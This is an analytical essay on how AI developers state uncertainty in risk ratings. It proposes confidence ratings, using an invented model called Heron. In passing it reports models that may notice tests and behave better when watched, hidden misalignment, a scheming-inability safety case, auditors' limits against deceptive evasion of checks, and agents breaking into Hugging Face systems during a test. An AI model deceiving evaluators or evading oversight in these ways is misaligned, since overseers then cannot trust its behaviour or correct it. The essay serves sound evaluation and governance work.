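Anthropic made a similar precautionary decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. Anthropic's label is more careful than OpenAI's in one respect, because "ASL-3" names a set of safeguards and a company can apply it without claiming anything about the model.

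Fourteen months later Anthropic was still unsure about this ability, which it now calls CB-1. A model has it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, calls it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. The company treated Opus 5 as if it did.

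The test results explain some of the difficulty:

| Test | Opus 5 | Score that Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.802 | above 0.80 |
| Second long virology task | 0.872 | above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.59 | 0.221, the average for experts |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | 7 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 |

Opus 5 scored far higher than the experts on the questions, barely passed one of the long tasks and fell short on the last test. These results don't show how much the model would help an undergraduate in a real laboratory. Trials comparing people working with and without the model would be more informative, but Anthropic didn't run any for Opus 5, because it thought the model was no more capable than one it had already assessed.

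It also gave a more general reason for not pursuing such questions. Once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, finding out exactly whether a model has crossed it is "less consequential", so the company may discuss the question in less detail. This is a reasonable use of limited resources, but it can make a precautionary designation permanent, because applying the safeguards removes the main reason to find out whether the model needs them.

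The wording is firmer for CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic "determined" that Opus 5 does not have this ability. But on the automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and slightly better on some. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be weaker based partly on a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 produced 17 in one run and none in another, where it gave no output for the last eight hours.

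The experiment consisted of three runs, one with Mythos 5 and two with an early version of Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not repeated the experiment at scale. The conclusion may well be right, since Anthropic had also seen Opus 5 get stuck checking its own work in other tasks. But "determined" suggests more evidence than the company describes.

Anthropic was more open about its doubts on 1 September, when it judged "with some uncertainty" that a newer model had not reached CB-2. That judgement is in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later and gave the same verdict in the executive summary of that model's *System Card* (2026), largely because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. If the models are that similar, the doubt about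 Mythos 5.1 should also apply to Opus 5.5, but the summary doesn't mention it.

### When tests stop ruling things out

Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to show that a model could not do the work of the company's AI researchers. If a model failed the tasks, Anthropic could be confident that it lacked abilities needed to speed up research dramatically. Passing was much weaker evidence that a model could do the researchers' work, because a model can be good at short, well-defined tasks and poor at deciding what to study.

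Opus 5 beat the top human scores on all but two of the tasks, so the tasks can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic still concludes that Opus 5 is below it, now based mainly on staff's experience of using the model daily. Anthropic also cites internal measures of research speed, which it publishes only in part, and an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

Opus 5 scores 162.1 on the index, with a 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3. Anthropic calculated the interval by repeatedly dropping a random fifth of the benchmarks and refitting the index, so it shows how much the score depends on which of these benchmarks are used. It can't show whether any of them measures the ability to run a research programme. The 95% describes the precision of one input to Anthropic's conclusion, though a reader might mistake it for Anthropic's confidence in the conclusion itself.

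The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that Anthropic was "going on vibes" now that the tests were saturated. That understates the evidence a little, since hundreds of researchers who use a model every day would probably notice if it could replace them. But the researchers work for the company that wants to release the model, and nobody outside it can check their impressions.

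In August, Anthropic wrote about an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. It said it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The risk rating stayed at "low".

### How doubt raised a rating

That statement comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, which assesses all the company's models together. Unlike OpenAI's levels, its ratings express the risk that remains after safeguards, so they combine likelihood and severity.

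Going by *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, and by the Axios article, two of the ratings got worse and a third stayed the same on weaker grounds:

| Danger | Rating | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes work | From "very low" to "low" | Anthropic was less certain |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Worse than before, but no higher than "low" | Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its screening |
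| Automated research | Still "low" | Anthropic was less confident |

Lower confidence raised the rating in the first row but not in the last. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the difference. For example, "low" may already have left enough room for doubt about automated research. But someone comparing only the ratings would conclude that the danger from misbehaving models had grown and the danger from automated research had not.

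The misalignment rating had risen gradually before that. In February 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it called the risk from the more capable Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than" the risk from earlier models. It kept this wording for Opus 5 on 24 July, and added that the model's ability to act covertly was no reason to be less confident than before.

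Three weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". According to Webull, a trading platform that carries company news, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because of uncertainty, partly after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic confirmed this reason in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, writing that "low" instead of "very low" "reflects our increased uncertainty".

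By Anthropic's own account, then, the rating rose mostly because the company had become less confident in its assessment. That can justify a higher rating. If the chance of a catastrophe seems to be one in 10,000 but might be one in 100, the average is well above one in 10,000, and an honest assessor should report a higher risk. For the same reason, the Sylvania analyst could hardly be "almost certain" on weak evidence. But the new rating doesn't show why it changed, and the reason affects what to do next. Anthropic would need better safeguards whether its models had become more dangerous or it had become less sure of its methods, but in the second case it would also need better tests.

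By 22 September, the summary no longer included the explanation. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains" that the risk is low, and referred readers to the August report. A reader comparing the Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cards could easily think that the newer model was riskier, though the rating had changed before Opus 5.5 came out.

Neither card gives a confidence level for the rating. The Opus 5 card has a section on how reliable its alignment assessment is, and discusses at length the problem that models sometimes notice they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. The card therefore has much of what a confidence statement should contain under the US intelligence directive, but the material is spread over many pages and doesn't end with an overall judgement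 of confidence.

Anthropic has stated its confidence more directly before. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it rated the overall risk as very low and said it had moderate confidence in one of the main claims behind that rating, that Claude Opus 4 lacked consistent dangerous goals.

### A chain of "unlikely"

In the August report Anthropic also attaches likelihood words to the steps of its argument. It claims that hidden, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It supports this with four lines of evidence, and describes what each suggests:

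- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- Tests of the models' behaviour suggest that it is unlikely.

None of the four is as strong as the conclusion. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one, but only if they are fairly independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 30%, and three findings are each three times as probable if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. If the findings are independent, they cut the odds by a factor of 27 and the chance falls to 1.6%. If all three would look the same whenever a model knew it was being watched, together they may cut the odds by little more than a factor of three, which would leave the chance at about 12.5%.

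Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, which could weaken both the first and the last line of evidence. The cod team had the same problem with its ten studies that shared an ocean model. The IPCC would record this by lowering its rating of the evidence. Anthropic has no such rating, so it has to express the doubt in either the likelihood word or the list of limitations.

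METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) begins with the review's limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes at its request, none of them to their conclusions. Readers can learn from these limits that the reviewers checked Anthropic's reasoning but did not independently check the evidence behind it, although this is not a confidence rating either.

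### Early warnings and company rules

Google DeepMind deals with doubt by adding an alert threshold below the "critical capability levels" in its framework. Its testers set the alert at a point that a model should reach some time before the critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack capability. Google said the model had not reached the critical level but a successor might do so within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

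"Alert reached, level not reached" is more informative than a precautionary "High" because it separates what the testers found from what the company fears. But its usefulness depends on the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level. A model that reaches an alert threshold set well below the critical level may still be harmless. If the tests miss some of what a model can do, it could pass the critical level before it triggers the alert. Outsiders also need to know how far the company trusts its tests, which the alert doesn't show.

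None of the three companies' frameworks appears to require a separate statement of confidence. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy of February 2026 calls for Risk Reports every three to six months that set out the dangers, the evidence, the safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk. A careful writer would have to discuss uncertainty to do this well, but could use any wording. Mowshowitz also thinks the policy is flexible enough for Anthropic to change almost any of it.

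The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with EU law, requires more of the companies that follow it. They must define tiers of risk and leave a safety margin below the point where the risk becomes unacceptable. The margin has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. Companies must also explain what could make their conclusion stop holding, much as the CDC lists developments that could change its bird flu assessment.

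A company can use a safety margin to allow for its doubts about a test without publishing a confidence rating. For example, a company that considers a score of 80% unacceptable might stop at 60% because it distrusts the test. Regulators can ask why it chose a margin of 20 points, but the public may not be able to, because the company sends its full report to the EU's AI Office and has to publish a summary only where necessary.

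### Assessors outside the companies

METR has sometimes declined to endorse a single number. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published several figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and said that none of them was robust. Readers had no official figure to plot on a chart, but they knew not to rely on any one of those published.

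In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. It used an existing calibrated scale, the British probability yardstick, and printed it with the forecast. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" before 2027, which on the yardstick means a chance of roughly 25–35%. AI developers rarely give outsiders judgements that are so easy to convert into numbers.

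The forecast has been hard to score, however. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Whether this counts as a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced" attack depends on how each word is defined. Even if it does, the forecast could still have been a good one, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. The centre doesn't appear to have given the judgement a confidence rating. A low rating would have shown organisations in 2025 that the estimate might soon change, and it probably should have changed.

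The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. The 2026 edition notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. It also lists gaps in the evidence for each topic. But it doesn't appear to use a fixed scale for likelihood or confidence, so readers can't easily tell whether its findings on cyberattacks, for example, are better supported than its findings on jobs.

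The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its executive summary and opening sections use no calibrated scale, and the panel doesn't appear to have announced any plan to adopt one. The full report is due in 2027.

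## Should AI risk levels carry a separate confidence rating?

If OpenAI had printed a confidence rating beside its cyber levels this year, GPT-5.3-Codex might have been rated "High (low confidence)" in February, when the company had no definitive evidence. Astra might have been rated "Critical (moderate confidence)" on 1 September, after the model had built a working attack on a hardened browser. Readers could have seen from the labels alone that the first rating was a precaution and the second was based on something the model had done.

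A hospital's security manager could respond differently to a demonstrated risk than to one that hasn't been ruled out. If a model has been shown to break into hardened systems, she should probably bring forward her software updates this week. If its developer just can't rule this out, she might first ask when the developer expects to know.

A low confidence rating would also show where more testing might be worthwhile, as it was for the untested spray but not for the well-studied kettle. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that assessors describe the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate, partly so that people outside the team can decide whether to gather more data. It adds that weak knowledge doesn't make an assessment bad. This is worth telling companies, which might otherwise avoid a "low" rating for fear of seeming careless.

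Finally, later reviewers can check a rating that comes with reasons. If a company says that a model is below High because it failed 40 attempted break-ins, a reviewer can ask a year later whether anyone has succeeded using the same model with better tools. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for such records. In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a doubt that could overturn a claim. Each card describes one defeater, the claim it affects, how serious it is, who reviewed it, what the company did about it and what risk remains.

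### What people have proposed

Safety engineers have worked on this problem through safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case usually ends in an unqualified claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that an executive who reads this still has to ask how sure anyone is that it's true, and they tried to express that confidence as a number.

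One worked example covers a small part of a safety case, the claim that if AI made a new kind of cyberattack possible, the developer would notice and take its model offline within seven days. The developer would have at most one day to detect the attack, five to revise its safety case and one to shut the model down. Each step needs evidence and an assumption linking that evidence to real life, such as that a rehearsed shutdown resembles a real one. The argument also assumes that nobody loses time between steps, which brings it to seven parts.

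If the parts are independent, the chance that all seven hold is the product of their separate chances. With invented figures of between 60% and 90% for each part, Barrett and colleagues got only 17% for the whole. To reach 95%, each part would have to be about 99.3% certain, because

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

A full safety case is much longer. Ten fragments like this one, each at 95%, would give about 60%.

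The method can also lower a company's total when its argument improves, because splitting one vague claim into five precise ones creates more places for doubt. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument, but not as a trustworthy measure of overall confidence. They cite an earlier interview study in which only one of 19 practitioners had a good opinion of such numbers.

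"Confidence" in this method means the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim, which is closer to the IPCC's 2005 numerical scale than to its present one. But the display Barrett and colleagues suggest for executives is more like the present system. It shows the numerical confidence beside separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement. An executive could see, for example, that the tests were good but no outsider had reviewed the argument.

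They also proposed a way to choose which doubts to investigate first. Doubts about the logic take priority. For the rest, a team adds the probability that the doubt will prove right to the confidence it would gain if the doubt proved wrong, then divides by the effort of finding out. One doubt in the seven-day example was that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks, and another was that managers might ignore the shutdown plan under pressure:

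(0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 for unnoticed attacks

(0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85 for the shutdown plan

The team should therefore look into detection first. However, adding the first two figures looks like a mistake, because a doubt with the same probability and effort as the first doubt but no effect on confidence would score 1.25 and still rank above the shutdown plan. Multiplying the two figures would avoid this.

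A proposal from 2026 rates the people checking a company's claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how confident independent auditors are in their conclusions:

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Very rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
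| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests and interviewing staff | Problems in systems they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Work with the company for years, with full access to its models | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Check continuously for deception, including in the computer hardware | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

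Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. The level doesn't depend on whether the findings are favorable, so auditors could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. But the level mostly reflects how hard the auditors looked, so two audits at level 2 might still rest on evidence of quite different strength.

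None of these publications appears to propose printing a confidence rating beside "High" or "Critical". Doing so would extend their arguments and raise problems they don't fully address.

### What could go wrong

Someone who sees "Low risk (low confidence)" may find the second "low" reassuring, when low confidence should make the risk rating less reassuring. Someone who sees "Critical (low confidence)" may instead dismiss the rating, as Hegseth dismissed the early assessment of the strikes on Iran. That reader may be right that the model probably isn't Critical, but even a small chance that it is can justify safeguards.

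Replacing "low confidence" with "barely tested" would help, because "barely tested" is harder to mistake for "safe". A sentence explaining the rating would probably help more, since Duke's participants used confidence better when they knew where the uncertainty came from. Nobody appears to have tried either change on readers of AI risk levels.

Companies might also come to prefer reporting low confidence. Tests cost money and can delay a launch, so a developer could do the minimum, publish "below High (low confidence)" and take credit for its honesty. A rule could prevent this by attaching consequences to weak evidence, such as tighter safeguards or a deadline for the missing tests. The developer would then have a reason to overstate its confidence, but that problem is easier to deal with because outsiders can ask to see the evidence.

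If assessors can choose any confidence rating, they may settle on "moderate", as intelligence analysts often seem to. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, avoids this by using a fixed rule to set the evidence level. Judges separately score each capability from 0 to 3 for how well the agent has achieved it. A safeguard that appears only in the developer's documents gets level E1, and one in the code gets E2. Higher levels depend on running the agent. A safeguard that looks excellent in the documents can therefore score 3 at level E1.

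The rule records what kind of evidence there is but not how good it is, so, like UKHSA's count of three kinds of evidence for bird flu, it could rank a sloppy test above a careful reading of the code. Assessors would also need permission to leave the rating blank when a case is too immature to support one, because a blank is then more informative than "moderate". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives no confidence rating for this reason in its worked example, a safety case for a company called RobotCorp.

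Another objection to a separate confidence rating is that safeguards need a yes-or-no trigger. A company either restricts access to a model or doesn't, so it could allow for doubt by setting the trigger low, without rating confidence. This works well for controlling safeguards. But AIGI (2025), a report from an Oxford research group on AI governance, says that risk tiers should also help the public understand specific risks, and people learn very little about a risk from a trigger that was set low to be safe.

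Readers could misread a separate confidence rating because it might refer to an action or to a claim. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) defines confidence as confidence that an action is warranted, rather than that a claim about the world is true. A driver can be sure that she should wear a seat belt while doubting that she will crash today. Likewise, a company can be sure that it should apply its Critical safeguards to a model while doubting that the model is Critical. If it printed "high confidence" beside "Critical" because it was sure about the safeguards, most readers would think it was sure that the model was Critical. The rating should therefore describe the claim about the model, and the company can list the safeguards separately.

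Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority might argue that a probability range makes a confidence word unnecessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also favours numbers. It gave a framework with "High" and "Critical" thresholds only 10% on one criterion because the framework's descriptions of the risks included no probabilities. A probability would be more informative than "High". An example helps show how far it could replace a confidence rating.

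### Three designs for one model

Suppose a company has built a programming model called Heron. The company applies strict safeguards if there is more than a 5% chance that a model meets its High threshold, which is the ability to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and write working attacks on them. Strict safeguards mean refusing most requests for attack code and selling the full version only to vetted security firms. Other models get ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse.

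Heron tried 40 times to break into a defended test network and failed every time. But the testers gave it only basic software, and a skilled attacker would add specialised tools. Staff estimate a 4% chance that Heron can break into such a network, and think any figure from 1% to 20% would be defensible.

They could repeat the test with the better tools in three weeks. They think there is a 95% chance that Heron would fail again, which would lower their estimate to 1%. If it broke in, the estimate would rise to 61%. These average out at the present figure:

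0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 61% = 4%

The company sets confidence by a rule so that assessors don't default to "moderate". Confidence is low if testers haven't given the model the tools that attackers would use, moderate if they have, and high if an outside team has repeated the result.

Here is what would happen to Heron under three designs:

| Design | Now | If Heron fails again | If Heron breaks in |
|---|---|---|---|
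| The label only informs | Below High (low confidence). Ordinary safeguards. | Below High (moderate confidence). Ordinary safeguards. | High (moderate confidence). Strict safeguards. |
| Low confidence can add precautions but never remove them | Below High (low confidence). Strict safeguards, and 60 days to run the test. | Below High (moderate confidence). Ordinary safeguards. | High (moderate confidence). Strict safeguards. |
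| A probability range with no confidence word | 1–20%, best estimate 4%. Safeguards depend on which figure counts. | 0.5–3%, best estimate 1%. Ordinary safeguards. | 40–80%, best estimate 61%. Strict safeguards. |

With the first design, customers learn that nobody has tested Heron properly, and a cautious bank might decide not to use it. But the company doesn't have to test it further. It could leave the rating at "low confidence" for as long as it sold the model, and learn only from news reports that the 5% case had happened.

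The second design forces the company to settle the question by a deadline or withdraw Heron from general sale. The deadline matters even though strict safeguards already apply, because without it the company could leave the question open indefinitely, as Anthropic has with CB-1.

This rule works in only one direction, so low confidence can't justify weaker safeguards. Suppose Heron had broken in once, in a test nobody had repeated, and the company had rated it "High (low confidence)". A sales manager couldn't argue that the evidence was too weak to justify strict safeguards. The company could remove the safeguards only after better tests had lowered the estimate.

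But the precaution would be unnecessary 19 times in 20, by the company's own figures, and people who defend hospital networks would lose a useful tool for up to 60 days. For a less dangerous ability, the company might keep ordinary safeguards and impose only the deadline. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) supports this kind of sliding scale, arguing that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible failures become more severe and harder to reverse.

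The third design gives readers the most information. A power company that wants to prepare for anything above a 1% chance can do so, whatever cut-off Heron's developer uses. Numbers also distinguish between very small chances better than words do. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", would cover both a one-in-200 and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe.

The company still has to decide which number to base its safeguards on. The best estimate, 4%, is below the cut-off and would mean ordinary safeguards, but the top of the range, 20%, would mean strict ones. The national launch of the spray posed the same problem.

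If the top of the range determines the safeguards, the third design gives Heron the same safeguards as the second at every stage. But staff under pressure to launch could narrow the range from 1–20% to 1–5% without running another test, and they might sincerely believe the new figures. In the second design, the confidence rating stays at "low" until somebody uses the better tools.

The numbers are also hard to produce. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate harm, not just ability. Analysts first estimate how much damage attackers would do with little or no AI, and how likely each step of an attack would be to succeed. Experts then estimate how much a model with particular test scores would change these figures. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' estimates and combines them to produce a range for the total harm.

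The range reflects the doubts the experts expressed, but not anything they all overlooked. Like the food authority's ranges, it also needs an accompanying explanation of what would narrow it.

The second design seems best for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, because it is the only one in which a missing test automatically has a consequence. The company could also publish the third design's numbers if it had a reasonable basis for them.

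### "Cannot rule out" in four statements

If Heron's developer wrote as AI companies often do now, it might say that it "cannot rule out" that Heron has reached High. The same finding could go into four statements. This is an illustration, and all the findings in it are invented:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Severity** | Attackers with this ability could shut down hospitals or power supplies. The worst attacks could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. |
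| **Likelihood** | There is about a 4% chance that Heron has the ability. Reasonable estimates run from 1% to 20%. |
| **Confidence** | Low. |
| **Evidence** | Heron failed all 40 attempts to break into a defended network, but testers didn't give it the specialised tools that skilled attackers use. A test with those tools will finish within 60 days. It will probably lower the estimate to 1%, but could raise it to about 60%. |

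The second sentence about severity follows the definition of "severe harm" in the framework that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked down, so companies wouldn't have to invent that part. The 4% is the chance that Heron has the ability, not the chance of a disaster. A disaster would also require someone to get around the safeguards and use Heron for a serious attack. A company that could estimate the chance of this should report it separately.

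The statement about evidence matters most because it lets readers judge for themselves some of what the IPCC sums up in a confidence level. If the company had room for only three statements, it should drop the word "low" and keep the explanation. The word is mainly useful for comparing many models quickly and for triggering a rule such as the one in the second design.

Companies may dislike publishing a figure such as 4%, because if Heron does break in, journalists will report that they called it improbable. But if a company gives each of 25 such models a 4% chance of having the ability, about one should turn out to have it. If the company had written "cannot rule out" 25 times instead, there would be no predicted number to check.

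### Who should set the rating

The people who test a model know the evidence best, so they should draft the rating. Staff responsible for the launch date shouldn't be able to change the rating.

But the testers also work for the company and may share its blind spots. They might think basic software was a fair test because everyone in the office uses it. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-assessment in other industries.

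Admitting doubt is also much easier than submitting to an outside check, so a company could easily write a frank paragraph about its uncertainty that nobody else had verified. Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave compatibly with human values. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, so the result is at most a hint of how common outside checks are.

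*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a check might work. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They then graded the support on a five-step scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", which they said did not measure probability.

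The grades depended heavily on how broad the claim was. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model was not reliably good at the stealth tasks DeepMind had set. They only weakly supported the claim that matters for safety, that the model would lack the necessary stealth in real use. Heron's developer would face the same gap between "Heron failed 40 attempts with basic software" and "Heron can't do this".

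The two reviewers found that grading made them examine the evidence closely, but that the grades themselves were "not directly useful". This is some evidence for putting the explanation of a confidence rating ahead of the rating itself. The team didn't rate its overall confidence in DeepMind's case, because it had unresolved doubts about the case.

The reviewers recommended that developers state their confidence in the main claim, or at least name the weakest parts of the argument. Ideally, reviewers should reach their own view before reading the developer's, so that a rating of "high confidence" doesn't influence them.

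That review took one person about four months of full-time work. OpenAI went from doubt to belief about Astra in 25 days, so outside ratings will often arrive after a company has made its decision. Heron's developer could publish its own rating at launch, marked "not yet reviewed", and add the outside one later. Either rating could go out of date quickly if, for example, the company gave Heron new tools. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire automatically when an important assumption is no longer true.

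Outside reviewers can judge only what they see, and a company that pays its reviewers can choose friendly ones. A published rating should therefore include what access the reviewers had and who paid them. If they and the company disagree, both ratings should appear with their reasons, as the intelligence agencies' did in the Iran estimate, because a compromise of "moderate" between "high" and "low" would reflect neither side's view.
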